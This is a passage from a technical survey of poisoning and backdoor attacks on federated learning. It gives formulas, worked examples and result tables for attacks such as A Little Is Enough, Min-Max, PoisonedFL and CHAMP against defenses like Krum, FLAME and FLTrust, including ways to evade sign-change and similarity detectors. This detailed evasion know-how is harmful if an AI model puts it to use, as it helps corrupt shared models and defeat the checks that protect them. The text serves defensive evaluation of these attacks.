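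Harm is the increase in test error rate or backdoor success rate that the update causes once it is averaged in. Raising *a* leaves the attacker fewer updates to choose from, so the curve never rises.

An attacker can usually do more harm with a stronger update that the server sometimes rejects than with the stealthiest one. Suppose harm is proportional to an update's strength, and the server accepts updates of strength 1 in 90% of rounds, strength 2 in 60% and strength 4 in 10%. The average harm per round is then 0.9, 1.2 and 0.4, so strength 2 does the most harm even though the server rejects it in 40% of rounds.

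Testers usually vary one setting of one attack, such as the stealth setting λ in Zhuang and colleagues' layer attack, and measure the harm at a few values. The most harm an attack could do within the same limits is at least as great as the harm they measure and may be much greater.

### Shifting every coordinate a little

Honest updates differ from one another, so an update can lie some distance from their average without looking unusual. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, use this disagreement as the attacker's allowance. For each coordinate j, every malicious client sends

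g_j = μ_j + zσ_j

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and z is the same for all coordinates. The attacker estimates μ_j and σ_j by training honestly on its own clients' data. The method assumes IID data and normally distributed values.

The attacker chooses z so that its value becomes the median. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie even farther out than its own. The other 24 of the 26 honest values should lie below the malicious one, which gives

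Φ(z) = 24/26 ≈ 0.923, so z ≈ 1.43

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Two is only the expected number of honest values beyond the malicious one. In roughly 40% of coordinates there will be fewer, and the median will fall slightly below the attacker's value.

The 2019 preprint divides by all 50 clients instead, which gives 48/50 = 0.96 and z = 1.75. But only the 26 honest clients' values follow the honest distribution, and only about one of them would lie beyond 1.75. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of honest clients, as does a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper.

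The corrected formula gives a small malicious group very little room:

| Malicious clients out of 50 | Largest z |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 1.43 |

Baruch and colleagues' experiments used shifts of 1 and 1.5 standard deviations with 20% to 24% of clients malicious, where the formula allows less than 0.4. Their results therefore do not depend on controlling the median.

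On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and each shifting its update by one standard deviation (z = 1), accuracy fell relative to its no-attack value by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations. Krum applied the full shift whenever it picked a malicious update. Krum's final error rate was about 0.80, almost the same as the 0.79 measured when every client shifted by one standard deviation.

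Backdoors needed even smaller deviations from the mean. The attacker trained a model on images with a bright square in one corner, then clipped each of the model's coordinates to within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. With 24% of clients malicious, the backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81% under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under plain averaging. Ordinary accuracy fell from 60% to between 52% and 56% under the three defenses.

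The NeurIPS reviewers objected that the models and datasets were small, and that the paper did not specify whether the malicious clients in the experiments could see the honest clients' data. The attack has nevertheless become a standard test, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses it with z = 1.5. A fixed z may be far from the most harmful value for a given defense and share of malicious clients.

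### Why small shifts hide and add up

Suppose a model has a million coordinates, and honest values vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each. An honest update is then at a distance of about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 from the mean. A malicious update shifted from the mean by half a standard deviation in every coordinate is at a distance of 0.0005 × √1,000,000 = 0.5.

The malicious update also looks more typical when the server compares updates in pairs. Two honest updates are about √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart, because their deviations are unrelated. The malicious update is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 from each honest one. A filter that ranks updates by how close their neighbors are will therefore rank the malicious update above any honest one.

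If 20 of 100 clients send this update and the server averages all 100, the attackers move the model by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per round. The random deviations of the 80 honest clients move it by √80/100, or about 0.09, so in a single round the attack is barely larger than the noise. But the attackers push in the same direction every round, so their shifts add up to 10 over 100 rounds. Because the noise changes direction, it grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, to about 0.9.

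This calculation leaves out honest clients' training, which pushes the model back toward a good solution as the attack pushes it away. If each round of honest training undoes 5% of the accumulated displacement, the displacement levels off at 0.1/0.05 = 2 instead of reaching 10. If it undoes 1%, the displacement after 100 rounds is about 6.3. The correction is weaker against backdoors whose triggers don't appear in honest clients' data.

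The calculation also assumes that the spread of honest updates stays the same, that the server keeps accepting the malicious updates, and that the attacker always pushes in the same direction. In the attacks that Xie and colleagues criticize, the direction changes.

### Using the spread of honest updates as the limit

In the example, the attacker used only half of the available distance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks that use all of it without knowing the server's defense. Both start from the honest average μ and add a multiple of a harmful direction p:

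g_m = μ + γp

The Min-Max attack uses the largest γ for which the malicious update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

max_i ‖g_m − g_i‖ ≤ max_{i,j} ‖g_i − g_j‖

The Min-Sum attack limits the total squared distance instead:

Σ_i ‖g_m − g_i‖² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖g_i − g_j‖²

Min-Sum lets the malicious update lie as far from the mean of the honest updates as the farthest honest update does, because a point's total squared distance to the honest updates depends only on its distance from their mean. In the million-coordinate example, both attacks allow a distance of about 1, or one standard deviation in every coordinate.

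The two limits differ when honest updates are less symmetrical. Suppose half of the honest clients send (1, 0), the other half send (−1, 0), and the attacker pushes along the second coordinate. Min-Sum allows a push of 1, while Min-Max allows 1.73, which puts the malicious update √(1² + 1.73²) = 2 from every honest update, the same as the distance between the two honest groups.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three choices of the direction p: the reversed honest average, its reversed signs, and the reversed standard deviations. When the attack was tailored to Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the standard deviations reduced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for the reversed average and 16.3 for the signs. On MNIST with Krum, the reversed average improved the model. The attacker can find a good direction in advance by simulating a small federation with data from the clients it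 controls.

The next table shows how much each attack raised the test error rate on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. Ten of the 50 clients were malicious, the data was IID, and the attacker could not see the honest updates. Only the tailored attack used knowledge of the defense.

| Defense | Error rate, no attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
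| Krum | 46.5% | +18.1 | +13.7 | +30.2 | +43.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.4% | +19.7 | +31.7 | +30.4 | +35.3 |
| Bulyan | 33.1% | +30.0 | +40.6 | +41.1 | +34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 32.3% | +19.4 | +38.7 | +27.9 | +45.0 |
| Median | 34.5% | +19.7 | +34.1 | +39.5 | +39.1 |

An attacker that doesn't know the aggregation rule but keeps its updates within the spread of honest updates can do most of the damage of one that knows the rule, except against Krum. Min-Sum outperforms Min-Max against Krum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to Min-Sum's updates staying closer to the honest ones.

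A small shift can also be harmless. On a dataset of shopping records, the A Little Is Enough attack raised the accuracy of a model trained with Krum by 17.7 points, apparently because the shift acted as regularization.

*FedReview* (2024) reports a more serious problem: in practical federated learning, Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective even when the server had no defense. The explanation is arithmetic. If p is the reversed honest average scaled to length 1, the malicious update equals

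g_m = −(γ/‖μ‖ − 1) · μ

Suppose the honest average μ has length 2 and the honest spread lets the attacker shift its update by γ = 1 in the opposite direction. The attacker sends 0.5μ, which still points the right way. If 20% of clients are malicious, the combined update is 0.8μ + 0.1μ = 0.9μ, so training slows by only 10%. If μ has length 0.2 and the spread is the same, the attacker sends −4μ. The combined update is 0.8μ − 0.8μ = 0, and training stops.

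Which case applies depends on how clients train. Earlier tests mostly used gradients or updates from a few training steps, where random differences are large relative to shared progress. Clients in a real system often take many steps, which makes the shared part of their updates larger. Testers should therefore run these attacks without a defense first, because an attack that does no harm there can't show that a defense works.

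### A separate length limit for each layer

A single limit on the whole update can leave much of the attacker's allowance unused. Suppose honest updates have length 4 in one layer and 0.3 in another, and a poisoned update has lengths 8 and 0.3. Scaling the whole poisoned update down to the honest length roughly halves both parts, even though the second layer was already within its normal range and the backdoor may depend on it.

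Yang, Yan and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, a paper from the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference, scale each layer l separately:

S_l = min(1, ‖Δ_l‖ / ‖δ_l‖)

Here δ_l is the poisoned change to the layer, and Δ_l is the change the server made to it in the previous round. The attacker can calculate Δ_l by subtracting one shared model from the next, so it needs no access to honest updates. After every pass over its data, the attacker multiplies each layer's change by S_l and continues training from the result.

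The experiments had 100 clients training on non-IID data for 300 rounds. The server picked ten per round, exactly one of them malicious. The researchers compared an unmodified backdoor, the same backdoor with one limit for the whole model, and the version with a limit for each layer:

| Model and data | Limit | Backdoor success, no defense | Malicious updates FLAME accepted | Backdoor success, FLAME |
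|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | None | 98% | 1% | 7% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Whole model | 90% | 90% | 46% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Each layer | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Whole model | 73% | 95% | 86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Each layer | 97% | 97% | 100% |

On VGG19, the two limited attacks had the same acceptance rate, but the one with a limit for each layer had twice the success rate of the one with a single limit for the whole model. The per-layer attack lost almost none of its success rate by staying within its limits. A tester with only the whole-model version would have concluded that a backdoor attacker must give up half of its success rate to avoid detection.

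The attack also got past the other defenses in the main comparison, including Multi-Krum, FLTrust and the spectral filter DnC, with an average success rate of at least 92% against each. DnC accepted 99% of the malicious updates and 72% to 79% of the honest ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack still worked against Multi-Krum and FLAME when the attacker took part in only one round in five, whereas Zhuang and colleagues' layer attack lost nearly all its effect.

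The length limit helped the attack surprisingly much against FLAME, given that scaling down a finished update does not change its direction. Repeated scaling during training may have led the attacker to a different solution, or the tested version of FLAME may have compared full models rather than updates, as the original pseudocode does. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They also include no defense that checks each layer's direction, which the attack does not constrain.

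### Searching along the edge of the accepted region

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents BAPerturb, an attack that targets the boundary of what a defense accepts. The paper distinguishes defenses that discard everything outside a region from those that gradually reduce an update's weight. BAPerturb treats the server's previous update as the center of the region. Against the first kind of defense, the attacker looks for an update whose direction is within a set angle of the center but which lies at least a set distance away. The attacker then reverses the signs of some of the update's entries and repeats the process each round so that the center drifts.

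The paper, presented at AAAI, tests 13 aggregation rules, including plain averaging. The simulations had 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, and the server picked 10% of the clients in each of 2,000 rounds. The table gives test error rates for six of the rules. SignGuard is a defense from 2022, and RoseAgg is one from 2024.

| Defense | BAPerturb, MNIST | BAPerturb, Fashion-MNIST | BAPerturb, CIFAR-10 | Strongest other attack, CIFAR-10 |
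|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| DnC | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| SignGuard | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| FLAME | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| RoseAgg | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, seven of the 13 rules ended with an error rate of 0.90, the same as random guessing. FLAME and RoseAgg largely withstood BAPerturb, but FedPerturb, a 2023 attack that changes only selected parameters, raised FLAME's error rate to 0.77. FLAME is therefore much less robust in this test than the BAPerturb results alone suggest.

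These results are hard to place on a trade-off curve. Zhao and colleagues report no acceptance rates and say only that the malicious share was below 50%. They also reverse the usual meaning of the Dirichlet parameter when describing data heterogeneity, so it is unclear how uneven the data was.

### When staying hidden is expensive

All these attacks exploit disagreement among honest clients, so they can do the least harm when the data is nearly IID. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that every attack they tested did more damage as the data became less IID. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses client heterogeneity as a proxy for the attacker's capability.

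More disagreement among honest clients can also mislead an attacker who doesn't know the defense. On FEMNIST, whose data is very uneven, Min-Max raised the error rate by 79.5 points under Multi-Krum but by only 1.1 under Krum. A few unusual honest clients stretched the limit so far that Krum could easily reject the malicious updates.

A small share of malicious clients weakens the A Little Is Enough attack by reducing both z and the weight of the malicious updates in an average. Random selection of clients has a similar effect. When the server picked only 10 of the 50 clients each round, the damage from Min-Max on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.7 points to 6.5 under the trimmed mean, and from 34.1 to 15.8 under the median. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the drop to the server picking hardly any malicious clients in many rounds.

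Attackers can also move the model less late in training. Zhang and colleagues note that honest updates vary less as the model converges. If their spread halves, a malicious update can move the model only half as far, and fewer rounds remain for small shifts to add up. This most affects attackers who need a change of fixed size, such as a particular backdoor. An attacker who only wants to stop further progress, as in the example where −4μ was enough to cancel the honest average, may still succeed because that average shrinks too.

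### Why limited movement can still ruin accuracy

A limit on distance is the same in every direction, but the harm from moving the model a given distance depends on the direction. Near a good solution, moving the model by a distance δ raises the loss by about ½cδ², where c is the curvature in that direction. Neural networks have both low-curvature and high-curvature directions. A movement of 0.1 adds about 0.005 to the loss where c is 1, and about 5 where c is 1,000.

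Accuracy can change even more abruptly, because it depends only on which class gets the highest score. If an image scores 2.00 for the right class and 1.99 for a wrong one, a change of 0.02 is enough to flip the answer. Tasks differ in how many inputs have scores this close. In Baruch and colleagues' experiment, when every client shifted its update by half a standard deviation, the error rate rose from 0.04 to 0.11 on MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

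High dimension makes distance limits weaker still. In the million-coordinate example, an attacker could put its whole distance of 1 into a single coordinate, moving it by 1,000 standard deviations, and the update would still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that the distance an attacker can move one coordinate grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. They designed Bulyan to prevent this by trimming each coordinate, but A Little Is Enough gets around the trimming by making small changes to many coordinates instead.

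Proofs of convergence do not guarantee a good model either, because a neural network's loss has many points where training can come to rest, and some of them give bad models. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that an attacker can steer training toward one of these points while the convergence guarantee still holds. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments, attacked models also converged to poor solutions.

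## Testing with an attacker who does not know the defense

A server can keep its defense secret, but it has to send the shared model to the clients that train it. By subtracting one round's model from the next, an attacker gets the combined update that the server applied:

g_{t−1} = w_{t−1} − w_{t−2}

The length of this vector shows how large a step the server is currently taking, and its entries show roughly which parameters honest clients change most. If the attacker has been pushing certain parameters upward and those parameters keep rising, at least some of the attacker's updates are affecting the model.

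The sequence of models also reveals information about the clients' data. Xie and colleagues reconstructed synthetic images from the first 40 shared models of a training run. A classifier trained only on these images misclassified 9.9% of real MNIST digits. However, the synthetic data was a poor substitute for seeing honest updates. Against FLTrust, the Min-Max attack raised the test error rate on MNIST from 3.4% to 12.6% when the attacker saw every honest update, but only to 3.7% with synthetic data. Attacks that work without inside knowledge have therefore taken other approaches.

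### MPAF: pulling the model toward a random one

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed an attack for fake clients, which an attacker can create by running many emulated phones on one computer. Fake clients have no genuine training data, so the attacker sees only the shared model. It picks a base model w′ that performs badly, such as one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

g = λ(w′ − w)

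where w is the current shared model and λ is a large number, 1,000,000 by default. If a parameter is 0.8 in the shared model and 0.1 in the base model, the fake clients push it down.

In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, Cao and Gong compared MPAF with two simpler attacks, one that sends random noise and one that reverses the server's last update. Under plain averaging, 10 fake clients were enough for any of the three attacks to reduce the model to random guessing. Under the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients running MPAF reduced accuracy by 32% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, while the simpler attacks reduced it by at most 4%.

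Clipping only partly protected the model against MPAF. On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, the error rate was 0.15 with no attack and no clipping. Under MPAF, it was 0.32 when the server clipped updates to the best norm bound before applying the trimmed mean. Tighter bounds narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but they also made the unattacked model much worse. The best bound was about 100, which is not comparable with the bounds of 1 or 3 in earlier experiments because this server multiplied the combined update by a learning rate of 0.01.

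### Why earlier attacks cancel themselves

Cao and Gong expected the fixed base model to keep their attack consistent from round to round. Xie and colleagues, including Gong, later measured this consistency by training on MNIST with the trimmed mean and counting the entries of each malicious update whose sign had changed since the previous round.

MPAF always flipped more than 35% of its signs. The attack by Fang and colleagues flipped about 10% during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error rate was high. In about the last 1,500 rounds, it flipped more than 40%, and the model recovered. Choosing every sign at random each round would flip 50%. MPAF's signs probably flip because, once a parameter is close to its value in the base model, small movements in either direction reverse the next push.

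Flipping the direction of small pushes wastes most of an attacker's effort, because opposite pushes cancel. If the direction has a 35% chance of reversing each round, 1,000 pushes of 1 unit typically add up to only about 43 units.

### How PoisonedFL works

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues built on this finding, never changes direction. It has five steps:

1. Before the attack, the attacker picks +1 or −1 at random for every parameter. All fake clients use this sign pattern s in every round.
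2. In each round, the attacker estimates how much honest clients changed each parameter. It scales its own last update to the length of g_{t−1}, subtracts it from g_{t−1} and drops the signs of the result. Rescaling this to length 1 gives the vector v.
3. It sets the length of the next malicious update to λ = c · ‖g_{t−1}‖, where c starts at 8.
4. Every fake client sends an update with the sizes from λv and the signs from s.
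5. The attacker checks whether the model has moved in the direction of s over the last 50 rounds. If not, it multiplies c by 0.7, but never lets c fall below 0.5.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the last combined update was (0.8, 0.6), and the attacker's last update was (3, −4). Scaled to length 1, the attacker's update is (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting this from the combined update leaves (0.2, 1.4), so the attacker infers that honest clients mostly changed the second parameter. With c = 8, the attacker next sends about (1.1, −7.9).

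The direction can be random because almost any direction ruins a trained model if the model moves far enough along it. When Xie and colleagues tried six random patterns on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 88% to 90% under FLTrust and 81% to 87% under FLAME.

The check in the last step is a binomial test. The attacker counts the parameters whose change over the window has the same sign as in s. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, each of the d parameters would match with probability ½, and the count X would follow the binomial distribution Bin(d, 0.5). The attacker concludes that its updates are getting through if

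Pr[Bin(d, 0.5) ≥ X] ≤ 0.01

In a model with a million parameters, this requires only about 501,200 matches, or 50.12%. The test can therefore detect a very weak effect, but passing it doesn't mean the attack is at its most harmful strength. An attacker who compared the damage at several values of c might find a more harmful one.

Xie and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that fixed the scaling factor λ at 100,000. It did about as well as the adaptive version against the median, the trimmed mean and a norm bound, but much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates. An attacker facing a norm bound therefore doesn't need feedback, as long as it keeps the same direction every round.

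### Results with 1,200 genuine clients

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. Xie and colleagues call this 20% because they divide by the number of genuine clients, but it is 16.7% of all clients. The server picked 10% of clients per round, so about 24 of the 144 participants were fake. Training lasted 6,000 or 10,000 rounds, depending on the dataset.

The table shows test error rates. The "strongest earlier attack" is the best of seven, five of which had access to every honest update.

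| Dataset | Defense | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Norm bound | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST | FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| MNIST | FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Norm bound | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FLTrust | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |
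| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Purchase | Norm bound | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% |
| Purchase | FLTrust | 21.5% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Purchase | FLAME | 12.3% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| Purchase | Multi-Krum | 11.1% | 17.0% | 73.6% |

Before PoisonedFL, FLAME seemed almost immune to untargeted attacks on MNIST. Norm bounding failed on all three datasets, even though its bound was set to the average length of the genuine updates in each round, which a real server could not calculate exactly.

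PoisonedFL does not depend on disagreement among honest clients. On CIFAR-10, it worked about as well on IID data as on highly uneven data, unlike the earlier attacks. With only 60 fake clients, it still broke every defense on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

### Why FLAME held on Purchase

FLAME withstood the attack on Purchase even though it accepted 44% of the fake clients' updates. Multi-Krum accepted 32% and ended with a far higher error rate. The difference was in how far the model moved from its starting point over the whole run, which was 66 under FLAME, 254 under Multi-Krum, 339 under the norm bound and 391 under FLTrust. Under FLAME, the poisoned updates still affected the model, and 95% of its parameters moved in the attacker's chosen direction, but they had not moved far enough for its accuracy to collapse.

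The distance may be short because PoisonedFL sets the length of its next update in proportion to the server's last step. If a defense keeps those steps short, the malicious updates stay short too. Multi-Krum does not clip, so a long malicious update that it accepts lengthens the server's step and therefore the next malicious update. The original FLAME clips accepted updates to the median length, which would stop this growth. But Xie and colleagues describe only FLAME's clustering step, so it is unclear whether their version also clipped.

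Evenly distributed data may also have helped on Purchase, where all the clients drew from the same pool and their updates should have clustered tightly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 data was also nearly IID and FLAME's error rate there rose to 80.1%.

The 28.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of a lasting margin. Because 95% of signs matched, the binomial test gave the attacker no reason to change the attack's strength, even though a different strength might have moved the model further.

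### A re-test with very different results

*XFED* includes a second test of PoisonedFL, with 20% fake clients. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attack cost.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | EMNIST, 50,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.6 | 62.4 | 72.2 | 58.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 14.0 | 50.9 | 43.0 | 22.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 20.4 |
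| FLTrust | 7.2 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| FLAME | 3.6 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

In the original experiments, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy on MNIST by about 85 points under both FLTrust and FLAME. *XFED* attributes the weaker results it found for PoisonedFL to the attack's sensitivity to parameter choices and to the cross-silo setting, in which a few dozen to a few hundred organizations all take part in every round. The cross-silo setting can't explain the results in the last column, where the server picked 500 of 50,000 clients per round.

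Shorter training is a more likely cause. The cross-silo runs lasted 250 to 1,000 rounds, compared with at least 6,000 in the original, and PoisonedFL depends on small shifts adding up over many rounds. The FLAME rows may also come from a different defense. *XFED* describes FLAME as discarding updates that lie too far from the shared model and does not mention clustering.

The disagreement about FLTrust is harder to explain. In a model with a million parameters of similar importance, a random sign pattern typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.001, positive or negative, with any given reference update. FLTrust should therefore give the fake clients scores near zero. Yet on Purchase, Xie and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.008 for a fake client and 0.007 for a genuine one. Weights are relative, so this could happen if genuine clients' scores were also near zero, for instance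 because the attack had already damaged the model. A new test could settle this by running for 6,000 rounds and reporting the cosine similarities before FLTrust turns them into weights.

*XFED*'s own attack shows more clearly what FLTrust can stop. Each compromised device trains honestly to get an update b and sends

b − μ · b/‖b‖

The attacker estimates μ from past shared models. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores extremes. It uses the length of the resulting vector as μ.

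This attack lowered accuracy by 44 to 79 points under *XFED*'s version of FLAME, but by only 2 to 9 under FLTrust. FLTrust limits the damage because the malicious update, as in the earlier Min-Max example, is a multiple of an honest one. If μ is larger than ‖b‖, the update points in the opposite direction and usually gets a trust score of zero. If μ is smaller, the update is a shortened honest one, and FLTrust restores its length.

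### Detecting the repeated signs

PoisonedFL's consistency also makes it detectable, because a fake client never changes the sign of any entry in its update, while a genuine client's signs vary from round to round. Xie and colleagues built a detector, GMM-Sign, that counts each client's sign changes over recent rounds. It fits two bell curves to the counts and flags the group with fewer changes, unless the groups are too close to separate. The server then removes the flagged clients and retrains the model.

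The detector identified the fake clients accurately until the attacker adapted. Each fake client then reversed the signs of a random share of the entries in its update every round and shrank those entries to 0.000001, so that they had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, reversing about 8% of the signs reduced the detection accuracy to zero, and the attack still ruined the model.

Surprisingly few reversals were enough. One possible explanation is that honest clients' updates keep counteracting the same attack, so their signs repeat too. The adaptation also leaves an obvious trace, because it changes the signs of entries that hardly matter. If the entries were all similar in size and their relative sizes stayed the same, a fake client's updates from two consecutive rounds would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. A detector that weighted each sign change by the entry's size might catch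 this version, but Xie and colleagues did not test one.

They did test a second detector, which relies on all fake clients sending the same update. It looks for clients whose updates lie unusually close to others', and it was even given the number of fake clients. The attacker got past it by adding separate random noise to each update. The noise was 1.2 times as long as the original magnitude vector, but averaging the updates of 24 fake clients shrinks it to about a quarter of that vector's length and leaves the shared pattern intact.

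A third defense scaled the model's total movement since the start of training down to a fixed length. On Purchase with the median rule, this lowered the error rate, but it remained high because the attacker still determined the direction of the movement.

*XFED* tested defenses that Xie and colleagues left out, using shorter runs, and found mixed results. Under PoisonedFL, Clipped-Clustering, which clips updates, splits them into two groups and keeps the larger one, lost 3 to 12 points. SignGuard, which groups clients by their shares of positive and negative entries, lost less than 9 points in six of eight settings, but about 40 in the other two. The runs were too short to test slow accumulation, and the attacker did not adapt to either defense.

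*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites PoisonedFL as a reason for servers to keep records of clients' behavior across rounds. It also describes malicious clients that disconnect and rejoin with new strategies. A server that identifies clients only by their accounts would lose its record of a fake client each time the attacker registered it under a new account.

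### Attacks guided by acceptance

PoisonedFL checks for a random pattern in the model's parameters. A backdoor attacker can instead check how the model behaves on inputs that contain the trigger. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) uses this check in an attack called CHAMP.

In each round, the malicious client trains six small reference models on its own data, three with different amounts of backdoored data and three with none. It then trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on images with the trigger. Applied to the new shared model, this classifier gives a score v between 0 and 1 for how backdoored the model looks. The client then trains its next update with the loss

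L = L_pois + α · L_prox, where α = 1 − (the average of v over the last few rounds)

L_pois measures errors on the poisoned data, and L_prox measures distance from the previous shared model. If the backdoor seems missing, α rises and the client sends a less conspicuous update. If it seems present, α falls and the client gives more weight to the poisoned data.

The experiments had ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The table shows backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10. The ordinary attack trains on the same kind of poisoned data without a penalty or feedback.

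| Defense | Ordinary attack | CHAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 3% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 1% | 83% |
| Bulyan | 1% | 82% |
| RLR | 26% | 97% |
| Median | 18% | 29% |
| FoolsGold | 47% | 48% |

The ordinary attack succeeded 51% of the time under plain averaging, so Krum and Multi-Krum made the adapted backdoor stronger. The median rule, by contrast, mixes values from many clients, so the attacker has more difficulty telling whether its update had an effect.

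The comparison does not isolate the value of feedback, because the ordinary attack also lacks the distance penalty. A fairer baseline would use the same penalty with a fixed α. McGaughey and colleagues tried replacing the classifier's score with the backdoor success rate. That version also got its updates accepted, but it kept α high for too long because the success rate rises later than the classifier's score.

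The choice of distance measure also mattered. The table uses different measures for different defenses, but an attacker who knew nothing about the server could not reliably match the measure to the defense. Cosine similarity worked best against the median but failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. The Huber loss, another measure, worked fairly well against all the defenses tested, with success rates of 27% against the median and 75% against RLR. The experiments did not include FLTrust, FLAME or a norm bound.

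*AMA* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an untargeted attack that does not use this feedback. The malicious client uses its own data to find the change to its local model that most degrades the model's predictions, and sends that change as its update. Wu, Guo and colleagues report that AMA does more damage than earlier attacks against plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median, Multi-Krum, RFA and FoundationFL. None of these is a trust-scoring, clustering or plain norm-bounding defense, so the results provide little evidence of how well AMA works against those three kinds.

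### What a real server would reveal

None of these attacks requires the server to announce which updates it accepted. They differ in how many shared models the attacker must see and whether the attacker needs training data.

| Attack | Shared models needed | Training data needed |
|---|---|---|
| MPAF | The current one | None |
| PoisonedFL | Consecutive ones, over at least 50 rounds | None |
| XFED | The sequence so far | Data on each compromised device |
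| CHAMP | One after each malicious update | Data for the backdoor task |
| AMA | The current one | The malicious client's own data |

In ordinary federated learning, the server has to send the current model to the clients it picks, so it can withhold a round's model from the attacker only if it picks none of the attacker's clients. If the server picks 10% of clients per round, an attacker with 240 fake clients is practically certain to receive every model. An attacker with 10 fake clients would miss about a third of the models and have to estimate the server's steps across the gaps.

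CHAMP depends even more on regular participation. Its single malicious client saw the result of each update in the next round. If the server had picked that client once every ten rounds, nine rounds would have passed before the client could check each update, and the backdoor might have faded by then. McGaughey and colleagues did not test this.

Access to training data determines which clients an attacker can use. MPAF and PoisonedFL work with emulated phones, so a server can make these attacks harder by verifying devices before they join. Even without such checks, the 20% share of clients assumed in these tests was demanding. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that fake clients are much less plausible when the participants are verified banks or hospitals. Device checks would help less in *XFED*'s scenario, where malware on genuine phones alters the updates and each infected phone acts alone.

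## Testing with attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PoisonedFL works across many rounds by always pushing in the same direction. Reinforcement learning is a more general way to plan ahead. A program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward over many steps. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action.

### The attack as a sequence of decisions

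Li, Sun and Zheng, in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, formulate an untargeted attack as a Markov decision process. The state is the current shared model together with the set of malicious clients that the server has picked. The action is the set of updates those clients send. Honest training and the server's aggregation rule then determine the next shared model. The attacker's reward is the resulting increase in the loss f:

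r_t = f(w_{t+1}) − f(w_t)

Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, because the intermediate losses cancel. The attacker can therefore accept a round in which it gains nothing if that leads to a worse final model.

Suppose one attack raises the loss by 1.0 per round, but honest training removes 0.9 of that before the next round. A second attack raises the loss by only 0.6 per round, but honest training removes just 0.1 of that. An attacker who looks only one round ahead will choose the first attack, even though over ten rounds it raises the loss by a total of 1, while the second would raise it by 5.

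### Learning inside a simulator

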